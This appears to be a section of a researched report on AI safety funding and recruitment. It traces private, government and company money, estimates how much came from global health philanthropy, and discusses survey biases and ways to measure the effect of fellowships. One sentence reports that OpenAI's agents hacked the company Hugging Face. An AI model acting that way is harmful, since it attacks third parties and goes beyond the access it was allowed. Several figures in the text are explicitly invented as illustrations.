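The FTX Future Fund was the shortest-lived of the large funders. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had cared mainly about farm animals as a student. In 2012 William MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job and donate the earnings. The fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By the end of June it had committed about $130 million to causes including AI, pandemics and forecasting. Its staff resigned in November, when FTX collapsed. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried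 of stealing from FTX's customers, and the lawyers handling the bankruptcy recovered some of the grants.

Nick Beckstead was the fund's chief executive, and MacAskill advised it. Both had campaigned for giving to people in poverty, although Beckstead was also writing about the far future then. Global health was therefore part of the grantmakers' past, but it was not the donor's main interest.

### Governments and companies

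Public money came later. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Most of this pays for the institute's own staff and computing, but the institute also makes grants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects that protect society from the effects of AI.

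Grants for AI safety research sometimes combine public and private money. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation ran a grant programme on safe machine learning that Open Philanthropy partly funded. Grant recipients could correctly list a government agency as their funder without knowing that some of the money came from a Facebook co-founder's fortune.

AI companies do not publish what they spend on safety, and they have given relatively little to outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners, had just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The partners' money also came mostly from technology. The partners included Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences (whose money came from Google), the Packard Foundation (Hewlett-Packard) and the McGovern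 Foundation, whose founder published computer magazines.

Companies spend most of their safety money on their own staff. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Customers and investors pay for it. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021, and Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. The salaries of Anthropic's first safety researchers therefore came partly from people who were also funding the field's non-profits.

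A company's safety spending is hard to separate from the rest of its budget. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, written by the contractor who mapped the field for MATS in spring 2026, describes Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The company has raised $3 billion and has an estimated 50 employees, but has published almost nothing. Counting even a third of the $3 billion as one year's safety spending would add more to the total than all the private grants of 2025. The contractor also found that the developers DeepSeek and xAI basically had no safety teams.

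### How much private funding there was

The MATS mapping should eventually give the best total, though it will describe the field just before the large increase in funding in 2026.

Adding up organisations' budgets also risks counting the same money more than once. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for example, helps Coefficient Giving administer grants and manages the expenses of 26 research groups. If it pays a group $100,000 out of a grant, that sum can appear in three sets of accounts.

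Counting what funders give avoids most of this. The table uses the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a list compiled in mid-2026, but replaces its estimate of $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 with Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million, and uses the actual result of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026. The bulletin has no 2026 forecast for the Long-Term Future Fund or for AISTOF, a fund with several donors, so the table assumes that each gives the same amount in 2026 as in 2025.

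| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 | Facebook |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Shares in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Not given |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Skype, and in 2026 also Facebook |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Skype, Facebook and others |
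| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Google |
| AISTOF | 10 | 10 | Several donors |
| Manifund, BlueDot Impact and the Long-Term Future Fund | 9 | 13 | Many donors |
| **Total** | **505** | **1,827** | |

Funders whose money came mainly from Facebook, Skype and Google fortunes gave $396 million of the 2025 total, or 78%. The true share from technology wealth is probably higher, since some of Longview's clients and the smaller funds' donors must also have made their money in technology. But some of Coefficient Giving's money came from donors outside Good Ventures, and their wealth may not have come from technology.

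The table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which has been spending Buterin's gift, and people who give directly to an organisation. A few grants also appear twice because some funders give through others. The 2026 column is even less certain. For Longview, the bulletin doubled the growth of the first half of the year.

### Two ways of counting global health money

A broad rule counts a grant as global health money if the donor or the grantmaker began in global health. Everything from Coefficient Giving qualifies. For 2025 that gives

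$$\frac{351}{505} \approx 70\%$$

of private grants. Using the bulletin's higher estimate for Coefficient Giving would raise the share only to 72%.

Under a strict rule, a grant counts only if the decision to fund AI safety demonstrably came from global health. None of the money in the table clearly passes this test, so the strict share is close to zero among the grants whose history is known. Moskovitz and Tuna's money is the best candidate, but the adviser who did most to bring their foundation to AI said that other things had convinced him. Tallinn was giving to Yudkowsky's institute while GiveWell's co-founder was arguing against it. Some smaller donors may well have moved from malaria to AI because of a cost-effectiveness argument, but the grant records do not include their reasons.

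The best objection to the strict rule is that it defines global health's contribution too narrowly. GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy, looked at AI because its founders had already decided to compare causes rather than start from one they liked. Most of the $351 million would again count as coming from global health if the rule included every decision people made using GiveWell's method.

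But the same method led Karnofsky to reject Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. The method made Open Philanthropy willing to consider AI safety, but the decision was different in 2015 because the evidence about AI had changed.

The broad rule can also mislead. It counts Moskovitz's $3 million for the organisation that runs LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, as global health money because he gave through GiveWell first. Yet rationalists designed the process that awarded the grant. The 70% is a sound measure of how much money passed through people and institutions that began in global health, but a poor measure of how much of the funding global health charity caused.

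Including government and company spending lowers the broad share. McAleese's 2025 list has 90 technical safety jobs at the large AI developers. The calculation below assumes that governments spent $150 million and that each company job cost between $1 million and $5 million, including computing. All three figures are guesses, and the companies don't publish pay or computing costs for these teams.

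| What counts as AI safety spending in 2025 | Total ($ million) | Broad global health share |
|---|---|---|
| Private grants | 505 | 70% |
| Private grants and governments | 655 | 54% |
| The same, plus company teams at $1 million a post | 745 | 47% |
| The same, plus company teams at $5 million a post | 1,105 | 32% |

The strict share stays near zero in every row. The broad share depends most on company spending. It falls to about 23% if the developers have twice as many safety staff as McAleese listed and each employee costs $5 million.

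### Money from AI companies themselves

Until recently, AI safety donors had made their fortunes by founding companies that had little to do with advanced AI at the time. That is changing. In October, the Axios reporter Bradley Olson noted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, holds 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion.

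The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but only part of that is for AI safety. It lists "AI resilience" as one of its three initial priorities, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Its other grants in 2026 include more than $125 million for biological and medical data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 community, arts and journalism organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The bulletin's estimate of $250 million for AI safety is therefore probably too high if AI safety is defined as covering only severe harm.

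Anthropic's founders and staff could eventually matter more. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press). About half the employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches these donations. Early employees could get a match of three shares for each one they gave.

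Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. Its announcement, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), says that the fund and the various pledges together cover roughly 20% of the company's shares. At the listing price, the parts are approximately:

| Part | Share of the company | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | 7.5% | 112 |
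| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | 75 |
| Employees' pledges and company matching | 7.5% | 113 |
| **Total** | **20%** | **300** |

The last part is what remains after subtracting the others from the total, so it is the least exact.

Hardly any of this had reached AI safety groups by early December. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the pledges do not commit anyone to a particular cause. Anthropic said the fund might, for example, pay for help for workers who lose out from AI. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reported that many Anthropic founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, so some pledged shares will presumably go to work on malaria or animal welfare.

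Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). If 5% of that went to AI safety, a share chosen only for illustration, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than all the private grants expected for the field in 2026.

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion and Moskovitz's $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund make up 56% of the $1,827 million expected in 2026, down from 70% in 2025. This share fell even though the money behind it nearly tripled, because other funding grew faster. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the share would be 65%. Including governments and company teams at the levels assumed for 2025 lowers the 56% to between 42 and 50%, and the actual share is probably lower because the companies have grown.

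Anthropic's donors will make the broad rule harder to apply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, holds shares in an AI company, but his history as a donor begins with GiveWell. In 2010 he wrote a guest post for GiveWell about choosing a charity, in which he compared how bad the deaths of an adult and an infant are. Another founder, Jared Kaplan, recalled that as doctoral students they spent a car journey discussing which charities do the most good.

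If the co-founders gave away 2% of their $112 billion each year and a quarter of that went to AI safety (both fractions are invented), the 2026 total would rise by $560 million. The broad share would be 67% if all of that counted as global health money because of Amodei's early interest, and 43% if none did. Under the strict rule it would probably not count, since Amodei was already working on AI safety in 2016 and owes the fortune to that career.

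Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' own share prices. Facebook and Skype money did not create this problem. Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, is funded largely by grants from Coefficient Giving, whose money still comes mainly from Facebook. But if shares in Anthropic and OpenAI pay for the next expansion, a fall in AI valuations would cut the budgets of the groups that check these companies, and some of those groups' donors would lose money if the checks found something serious.

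## Recruitment or selection: would they have come anyway?

Surveys and CVs rarely separate causal recruitment, which brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out or come later, from selection, which picks up people who were coming anyway. A route that appears in hundreds of biographies may have added fewer people to AI safety than one that appears in only a few, if the people who took the common route would have found another way in and those who took the rarer one would not have.

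### Counting what a route adds

Let $p_i$ be the chance that person $i$ would have entered AI safety if route $R$ had not existed and everything else had stayed the same. Someone who would certainly have entered anyway adds nothing to the route's total, and someone who would certainly have stayed out adds one whole researcher. The route's causal contribution is the sum over everyone who names it:

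$$C_R = \sum_{i \in R} (1 - p_i)$$

The table compares two invented routes. Twice as many people name route A, but most of them would have entered anyway.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| People who name it | 40 | 20 |
| Chance that each would have entered anyway | 70% | 20% |
| Researchers added | 40 × 0.3 = 12 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 |
| Years of work added | 12 × 10 + 28 × 2 = 176 | 16 × 10 + 4 × 2 = 168 |

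A survey would rank A first, although B added more researchers. The last row allows for timing, since a route also helps if it brings someone in sooner. Let $L_i$ be the years a person spends in the field, and $d_i$ the years she would have lost by entering later without the route. The contribution in years of work is then

$$Y_R = \sum_{i \in R} \left[(1 - p_i)L_i + p_i d_i\right]$$

The table assumes ten years in the field for everyone and a delay of two years for those who would have entered anyway. A is ahead again on this measure, as it is for any delay longer than 20 months.

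The contributions of different routes do not add up to the size of the field. Suppose a researcher found both LessWrong and a student group. With either one alone, she would have had a 90% chance of entering the field, and with neither, a 10% chance. Without LessWrong, the field would lose a tenth of a researcher on average, and the same is true of the student group, but without either it would lose nine tenths. When every step is necessary, the separate contributions add up to more than the total. If Ana, the invented researcher with the malaria pledge and the machine learning doctorate, needed her student group, her doctorate and her fellowship, each gets credit for one whole researcher, so the credits add up to three for one person.

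### Why survey answers mislead about causes

Most surveys of routes into the field include only people who entered it, so they miss people who took the same route and ended up elsewhere. Suppose half of all AI safety researchers had read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel (an invented figure). That would be striking if one in twenty similar people outside the field had read it, but would mean little if half of them had. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey doesn't allow this comparison because it invited only people whose careers looked promising.

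Successful people are also more likely to answer surveys. Holton and Yagudin (2024) assessed AI Safety Camp, where newcomers spend a few weeks on a team project under a mentor. Of the 24 former participants who replied to their survey, four (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the other 225 participants, those four are 1.6% of all participants.

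People tend to remember their past as leading up to what they now believe. An AI researcher may remember an essay on superintelligence but forget the malaria leaflet that got her to the meeting where someone recommended the essay. Open Philanthropy may have encouraged this by asking for an "origin story" just before it asked which factors had mattered most. It told respondents to leave out anything equally true of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, such as siblings or classmates. That is a sensible rough baseline, but a sibling may have lacked the interest in ethics or computers that would have led the respondent to the field by another path. The questionnaire also asked whether another event would have had a similar effect, but none of the four measures of influence adjusts for the answers.

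Even simple questions about contact with a movement can produce unreliable answers. *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA* (Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis, 2022) analysed responses from 938 students at New York University. About 41% said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 7.4% clearly knew what it was. Almost 15% considered themselves members of its community, though under 1% had taken part in the university's group.

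The list of possible answers also affects which routes get credit. Open Philanthropy jumped up the rankings when a list included its name, and influences left off a list get less credit. Respondents could write in their own top influences, but write-ins made up only 6% of the choices. Answers to the open questions showed that the blog Wait But Why, which was not on the list, had mattered to a few respondents.

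When a movement's membership changes, it can look as if its members have changed their minds. Suppose 60 members favour global health and 40 favour AI. If 30 of the global health supporters leave, AI's share rises from 40% to 57%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

*EA Survey 2018 Series* found that more involved effective altruists favored AI more and global poverty less. When a reader asked why, one of the analysts suggested that people might change their views as they became more involved, that supporters of lower-status causes might leave, or that some other trait might make people more involved and more interested in AI. The analyst knew many people who talked about leaving over the movement's priorities but none who had left, and thought only data on the same individuals over time could show how much each explanation mattered. Among the 184 people matched between 2015 and 2017,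 some did change their minds, but that group excludes anyone who drifted away.

This question is harder to answer because surveys define engagement largely by direct work on the movement's causes, as one reader of the 2022 results pointed out. A doctor who gives a fifth of her salary to malaria charities may therefore count as less engaged than a junior AI researcher. That year, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to causes concerned with the long-term future, and 13% only to causes such as global poverty. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. The definition alone could explain some of this gap.

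### What effective altruists think they would have done

About 600 people answered a supplement to the EA Survey between December 2023 and January 2024. One question was whether they would still have got involved in effective altruism if the community had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. Of those who answered this question, 57.2% thought it at least probable that they would have, and 31.5% thought they probably would not have. Most also said that the general ideas of effective altruism had mattered more to them than any specific cause.

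These answers do not isolate the effect of global health, because respondents may have had different causes in mind, such as malaria, farm animals or AI. Without its work on global health, the movement could have lost anywhere from none of these members, if everyone who said no had come for AI, to nearly a third, if they had all come for global health. The question was also about joining effective altruism, which often does not lead to a job in AI safety. The survey missed people who had joined for global health and left as the movement turned towards AI, many of whom would presumably have said no.

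If someone found the field's ideas in two separate ways, that is better evidence that they would have come anyway. In the 2020 survey, 13 people had discovered two sets of ideas independently, so they would still have found one set without the other.

Open Philanthropy expected that it had missed many such cases. Others never arise, because people who find one community hear about the rest from its members. For example, someone who would have found GiveWell on her own in 2015 can't do so if a LessWrong post sends her there in 2014. Even when someone does discover two communities independently, either one alone might not have led to a career in AI safety.

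Some counts of first contact already include a guess about what was replaceable. In classifying the 2020 answers, Rose credited the Harry Potter novel even when a friend had casually recommended it. Rose reasoned that anyone could have made the recommendation but only the novel could have had its effect, though Rose also wondered whether this distinction was a good one. A stricter rule applied to Peter Singer, who was credited with a first contact only if the work mentioned effective altruism. People who had read "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" and separately discovered the movement later went into other categories, so the count may understate how many had started from an argument about poverty.

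The 2024 EA Survey examined 1,196 written answers to see whether outreach had led to each person's first contact with effective altruism. Active outreach, such as an advertisement or a talk by a prominent member, had led to 31.2% of these first contacts. Another 24% of people had come across something effective altruists had made, for example while searching online for careers that do good. The remaining 44.8% had heard of the movement in some other way, such as from a friend or a newspaper.

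Outreach accounts for 55.2% of first contacts, but the share it caused could be higher or lower. A student who saw an advertisement in March might have heard about the movement from a classmate in April anyway. And a friend who told someone about effective altruism may have learned of it from an advertisement, though the analysts did not count such contacts as outreach.

### Students who were already inclined

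Caviola and colleagues' survey at New York University helps to distinguish being inclined towards a movement from being likely to find it unaided, since the word "selection" tends to cover both.

The study measured students' expansive altruism, the willingness to spend one's own time or money helping others, including distant strangers, and their effectiveness-focus, the willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even when another option has more emotional appeal. The students also read a one-page introduction to effective altruism. Eighty-three of them (8.8%) scored at least 5 out of 7 on both traits, on agreement with the introduction and on interest in learning more. Only 12 of the 83 clearly knew about effective altruism already.

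In a separate sample, 81% of effective altruists scored at least 5 on both traits, compared with 11.8% of the students and 14% of a sample of Americans. Hearing about the movement does not seem to produce the traits, because students who knew about it scored no higher than the rest. People with these traits are much more likely to join, though years of membership might strengthen them.

Most of the inclined students had not found the movement, so this evidence for selection may be weaker than it looks. Caviola and colleagues estimated that about 3,800 students at the university would be very sympathetic to effective altruism but did not know of it. The local group had 92 people on its introductory programme that term. A recruiter who reaches one of the 3,800 may make a large difference to that student's career, even though the student was already inclined to agree.

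Whether students hear about effective altruism seems to depend partly on local outreach. In a campus study of about 100 people at each university, Emma Abele of the Global Challenges Project, which supported student groups, found that 17% knew of effective altruism at Stanford, 13% at the London School of Economics and 3% at Columbia. The differences roughly matched how much outreach each university had received. However, more outreach may have gone to universities where students were already interested, so it may not explain the whole difference.

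Few of the sympathetic students acted on their interest. In the New York survey, 27% of students said they would like a newsletter about effective altruism, but fewer than one in ten of them clicked on the link the survey gave them, and at most two people signed up with a university address. Some of the 3,800 may therefore lack the initiative that leads others to find a movement and act on its ideas. If so, they are a poor guide to what existing members would have done without a student group.

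The students were also much less interested in AI than in poverty. Of seven possible ways to use a career, working on AI risk was the least popular, even though they had just read an argument for taking it seriously. They gave these answers in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. A student who starts university now will probably hear about dangerous AI whether or not anyone recruits her. So if a group brought in many people in 2015 who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, such people may be a smaller share of those who join it today.

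### What fellowships add

Fellowships can ask about a more specific alternative, because participants often know what else they might have done with those months. When MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they might have done it with one. Fellows could choose several answers, so between 24% and 37% chose at least one of these two. Working at a technology company on something other than alignment was a possibility for 21%, and taking classes was one for 13%. But a fellow who would have spent that winter at a technology company might still have moved to AI safety the following summer.

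MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. It reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Ten per cent said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Since only 68% had published any alignment research, the 78% presumably refers to those who had published. That figure is also hard to use in the formula because it combines two answers, and "possibly" could mean a chance of 10% or 50%.

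In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026) argued in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that people this motivated are the most likely to have reached alignment research anyway. That is plausible, but someone might also work unpaid for a summer because she sees no other way to get an experienced mentor.

A programme can also affect what people do in the field more than whether they enter it. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. He had been preparing for safety work for years before he applied, so he would probably have entered the field anyway. But if he is right about Apollo, MATS contributed a great deal to what he did next, including creating jobs for other people.

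In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections, and 21 that a mentor had provided a reference. MATS treats these results as an upper bound on its effect, since engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to reply. Improved skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only determine which of several capable applicants gets a job.

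Thomas-Walters made a similar point after auditing 17 talent programmes, none of which had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. A placement enlarges the field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and the employer would not have found someone equally good. With over 2,000 people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026, many junior posts would probably have gone to another capable applicant. One reader of the audit replied that fellowships could still save employers time by identifying good candidates.

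The most careful published estimate is Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp, because they traced the careers of 101 people from three camps rather than relying only on what participants said. Not counting camp projects, 21 of the 101 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. Holton and Yagudin then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction after attending.

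They concluded with 70% confidence that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp. A camp of 100 people therefore adds 5 to 10 researchers, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each.

Holton had expected hardly any such cases. But the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight may have been about to change direction anyway. The camp's organisers also commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, two of whose directors were former participants, though Holton investigated independently. A tenth is a small share, but may be a respectable result for a few weeks of part-time work.

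### Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano

Two of the people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* have long public records, so they are good cases for testing how much we can learn about causes from a biography. In *My donation for 2009*, his guest post for GiveWell, Amodei described himself as a physics student at Princeton interested in "what I can do to make the world a better place". He thought it was important to give away a significant part of his income and had several long conversations with GiveWell's staff about where to give it.

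In December 2012, GiveWell (2012) took notes on a conversation with eight people. Three of them, Amodei, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, published *Concrete Problems* with three other authors in 2016. Amodei later worked at OpenAI and left in late 2020 to co-found Anthropic, partly over concerns about OpenAI's leadership. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, had joined Anthropic to work on its plans for handling advanced AI safely.

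Amodei's interest in effective charity predates his best-known safety paper by six years, but the dates fit several explanations. Comparing charities may have led him to AI safety by teaching him to look for large, neglected problems. Working in machine learning may have convinced him of the danger, whatever he thought about charity. Or a wish to do good, which he already had as a student, may have led him to both. Without GiveWell, the field would have lost him only if his interest in charity was a necessary step. The 2010 post is about choosing a charity, so it doesn't show whether he needed that step.

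Christiano's career spans even more routes. He wrote a paper on logic with Yudkowsky in 2013 and finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017. According to Filan's (2021) introduction to a podcast interview with him, he then ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, became a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute and moved to the Alignment Research Center. A historian could use this record to assign him to either the rationalists or academic computer science.

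In an online question-and-answer session in 2021, Christiano wrote that he had left OpenAI largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems. In *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019), he said he saw no good evidence yet for the confident pessimism of some researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, so he was not a follower of Yudkowsky even though they wrote a paper together. These explanations are good evidence of why he changed jobs and where he disagreed with colleagues, but they don't show whether he would have entered the field if LessWrong or GiveWell had not existed.

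His record also shows that he influenced GiveWell's offshoot, Open Philanthropy, which consulted him while investigating the risks of AI in 2015, the year it began to fund work on them (Open Philanthropy, 2015). He told its staff that faster progress in AI might leave society less prepared, but that he was very unsure whether it would raise or lower existential risk overall. When a later researcher credits Open Philanthropy with bringing her into the field, some of that credit belongs to the AI researchers who had advised it.

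### Did global health make AI risk respectable?

If one researcher had never encountered GiveWell, much less would have changed than if GiveWell had never existed. Someone could accept that few researchers came to AI because of global health charity and still think it was indispensable, since it made AI risk respectable. On this view, warnings about superhuman machines sounded like science fiction on an internet mailing list, and people listened only once the warnings came from a movement known for careful work on problems that everyone agreed were real.

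Caviola and colleagues asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how excited various goals would make them about joining the effective altruism community. Reducing extreme poverty averaged 5.1, and reducing the risk of human extinction averaged 4.5. A group that recruits by talking about malaria would probably attract more students than one that talks about extinction, and could introduce them to AI later.

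GiveWell also gave advocates of AI work a benchmark. One LessWrong reader started from a claim that Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, saved eight lives per dollar. Using GiveWell's figures for the best life-saving charities, the reader calculated that this would make the institute at least 1,500 times as effective. GiveWell itself was unconvinced by the institute.

But people had already been taking up AI risk without this help. Justin Shovelain and Jaan Tallinn came to it through Yudkowsky's writing, and Russell, Hinton and Bengio through their own field. Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, became more willing to take the risk seriously after Russell did, so scientists helped make the subject respectable to him.

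The connection with global health could also put people off. It was one reason Dylan Matthews objected to the talk of AI at the 2015 conference.

At New York University, students who knew about effective altruism did not find the AI argument more convincing than other students did, as they should have if respectability carried over from charity to AI. Students who agreed with the introduction to effective altruism were slightly more likely to find the AI argument plausible, but the correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation. This is not a decisive test, because every student read the introduction first, so the survey cannot show how they would have reacted to the AI argument alone.

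The respectability claim is most plausible for effective altruists and their donors between about 2012 and 2016. Few famous scientists had spoken about AI risk then, and Karnofsky's opinion mattered a great deal to people who trusted GiveWell. The claim is much less plausible for people who entered the field after 2023. By then, Hinton and Bengio had warned about AI risk and governments had begun to open AI safety institutes.

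### Studies that could settle it

The simplest improvement would be to follow the same people for several years, starting before they choose a career. Researchers could ask a group of new students, and then ask them again each year, what they had read, which problems they thought most important and what work they planned to do. This would record their beliefs without relying on memory, and would distinguish members who changed their minds from members who left. The researchers would need to keep contacting people after they lost interest, which the EA Survey does not do. Even then, students who joined a group might differ from those who stayed away, so the study would show the order of events more reliably than the cause.

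Fellowships could better estimate their own effect by comparing applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. If the two groups are almost equally able and motivated, a later difference between them is probably due to the fellowship. Thomas-Walters proposed checking which applicants were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Much of that information is already public, and programmes keep their old application scores, though they would need a legal basis for using the scores in research.

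Selection is noisy enough for the comparison to make sense. Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher who rated 60 junior colleagues on a ten-point scale at two different times. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. One of the two strongest performers had first been rated "below average".

MATS's summer 2026 round shows what such a study would involve. About 2,200 people applied, roughly 600 reached the final stage and about 120 received offers. The line at 600 looks like a convenient cutoff, because a numerical score helped to determine who passed it. But only one in five of those above the line got a place, and the share was probably lower close to the line. The effect of a place would be

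$$\frac{\text{jump in the share working in AI safety}}{\text{jump in the share given a place}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of applicants just above the line get a place, and that 32% of all applicants just above the line later work in AI safety, compared with 30% just below. Dividing the two-point difference by the 10% who got a place shows that a place raises a person's chance of working in AI safety by 20 percentage points. That is a large effect, but detecting the two-point difference reliably would take more than 8,000 applicants on each side of the line.

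Comparing the 120 people who received offers with the 120 who came closest to receiving one would work better. A study of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 18 percentage points, and several programmes could combine their data to find smaller ones. Mentors rank their own applicants, so researchers would have to compare people within each mentor's list. Rejected applicants can also join another fellowship. The study would then measure the advantage of MATS over the next-best programme and understate the combined effect of fellowships.

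A member of another training programme, ML4Good, objected that most of a programme's value comes from its few best participants, who are never near the cutoff. When an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both arguments could be right, but a cutoff study would measure only the effect on borderline applicants.

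A lottery among the strongest applicants would avoid this problem. Ryan Kidd of MATS resisted the idea. He said that the programme mainly aims to speed people up, that its volunteer mentors insist on choosing their own fellows, and that weaker cohorts would be a serious loss if very powerful AI is only a few years away. Thomas-Walters answered that this urgency was a reason to start with the cutoff study, which needs only past records and would not change who gets in.

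Outreach is easier to randomise, because nobody loses a place. *Pilot study results*, from an undergraduate psychology thesis, tested whether telling people how widely charities differ in cost-effectiveness would increase their interest in effective altruism. It found no increase, although a small pilot could easily miss a modest effect. Teaching may work better than a short text. In an experiment with university ethics classes, 43% of students taught about eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of a control group.

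A similar experiment could test the respectability argument. Researchers would invite some students to a talk on global health that later turned to AI, invite others to a talk on AI alone, and leave a control group uninvited. If 0.5% of the control group and 1% of an invited group eventually entered AI safety (these figures are also invented), the experiment would need about 4,700 students in each group to detect the difference reliably. It would also take years, since the people in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had typically taken two to four years after first contact just to come to its advisers' attention.
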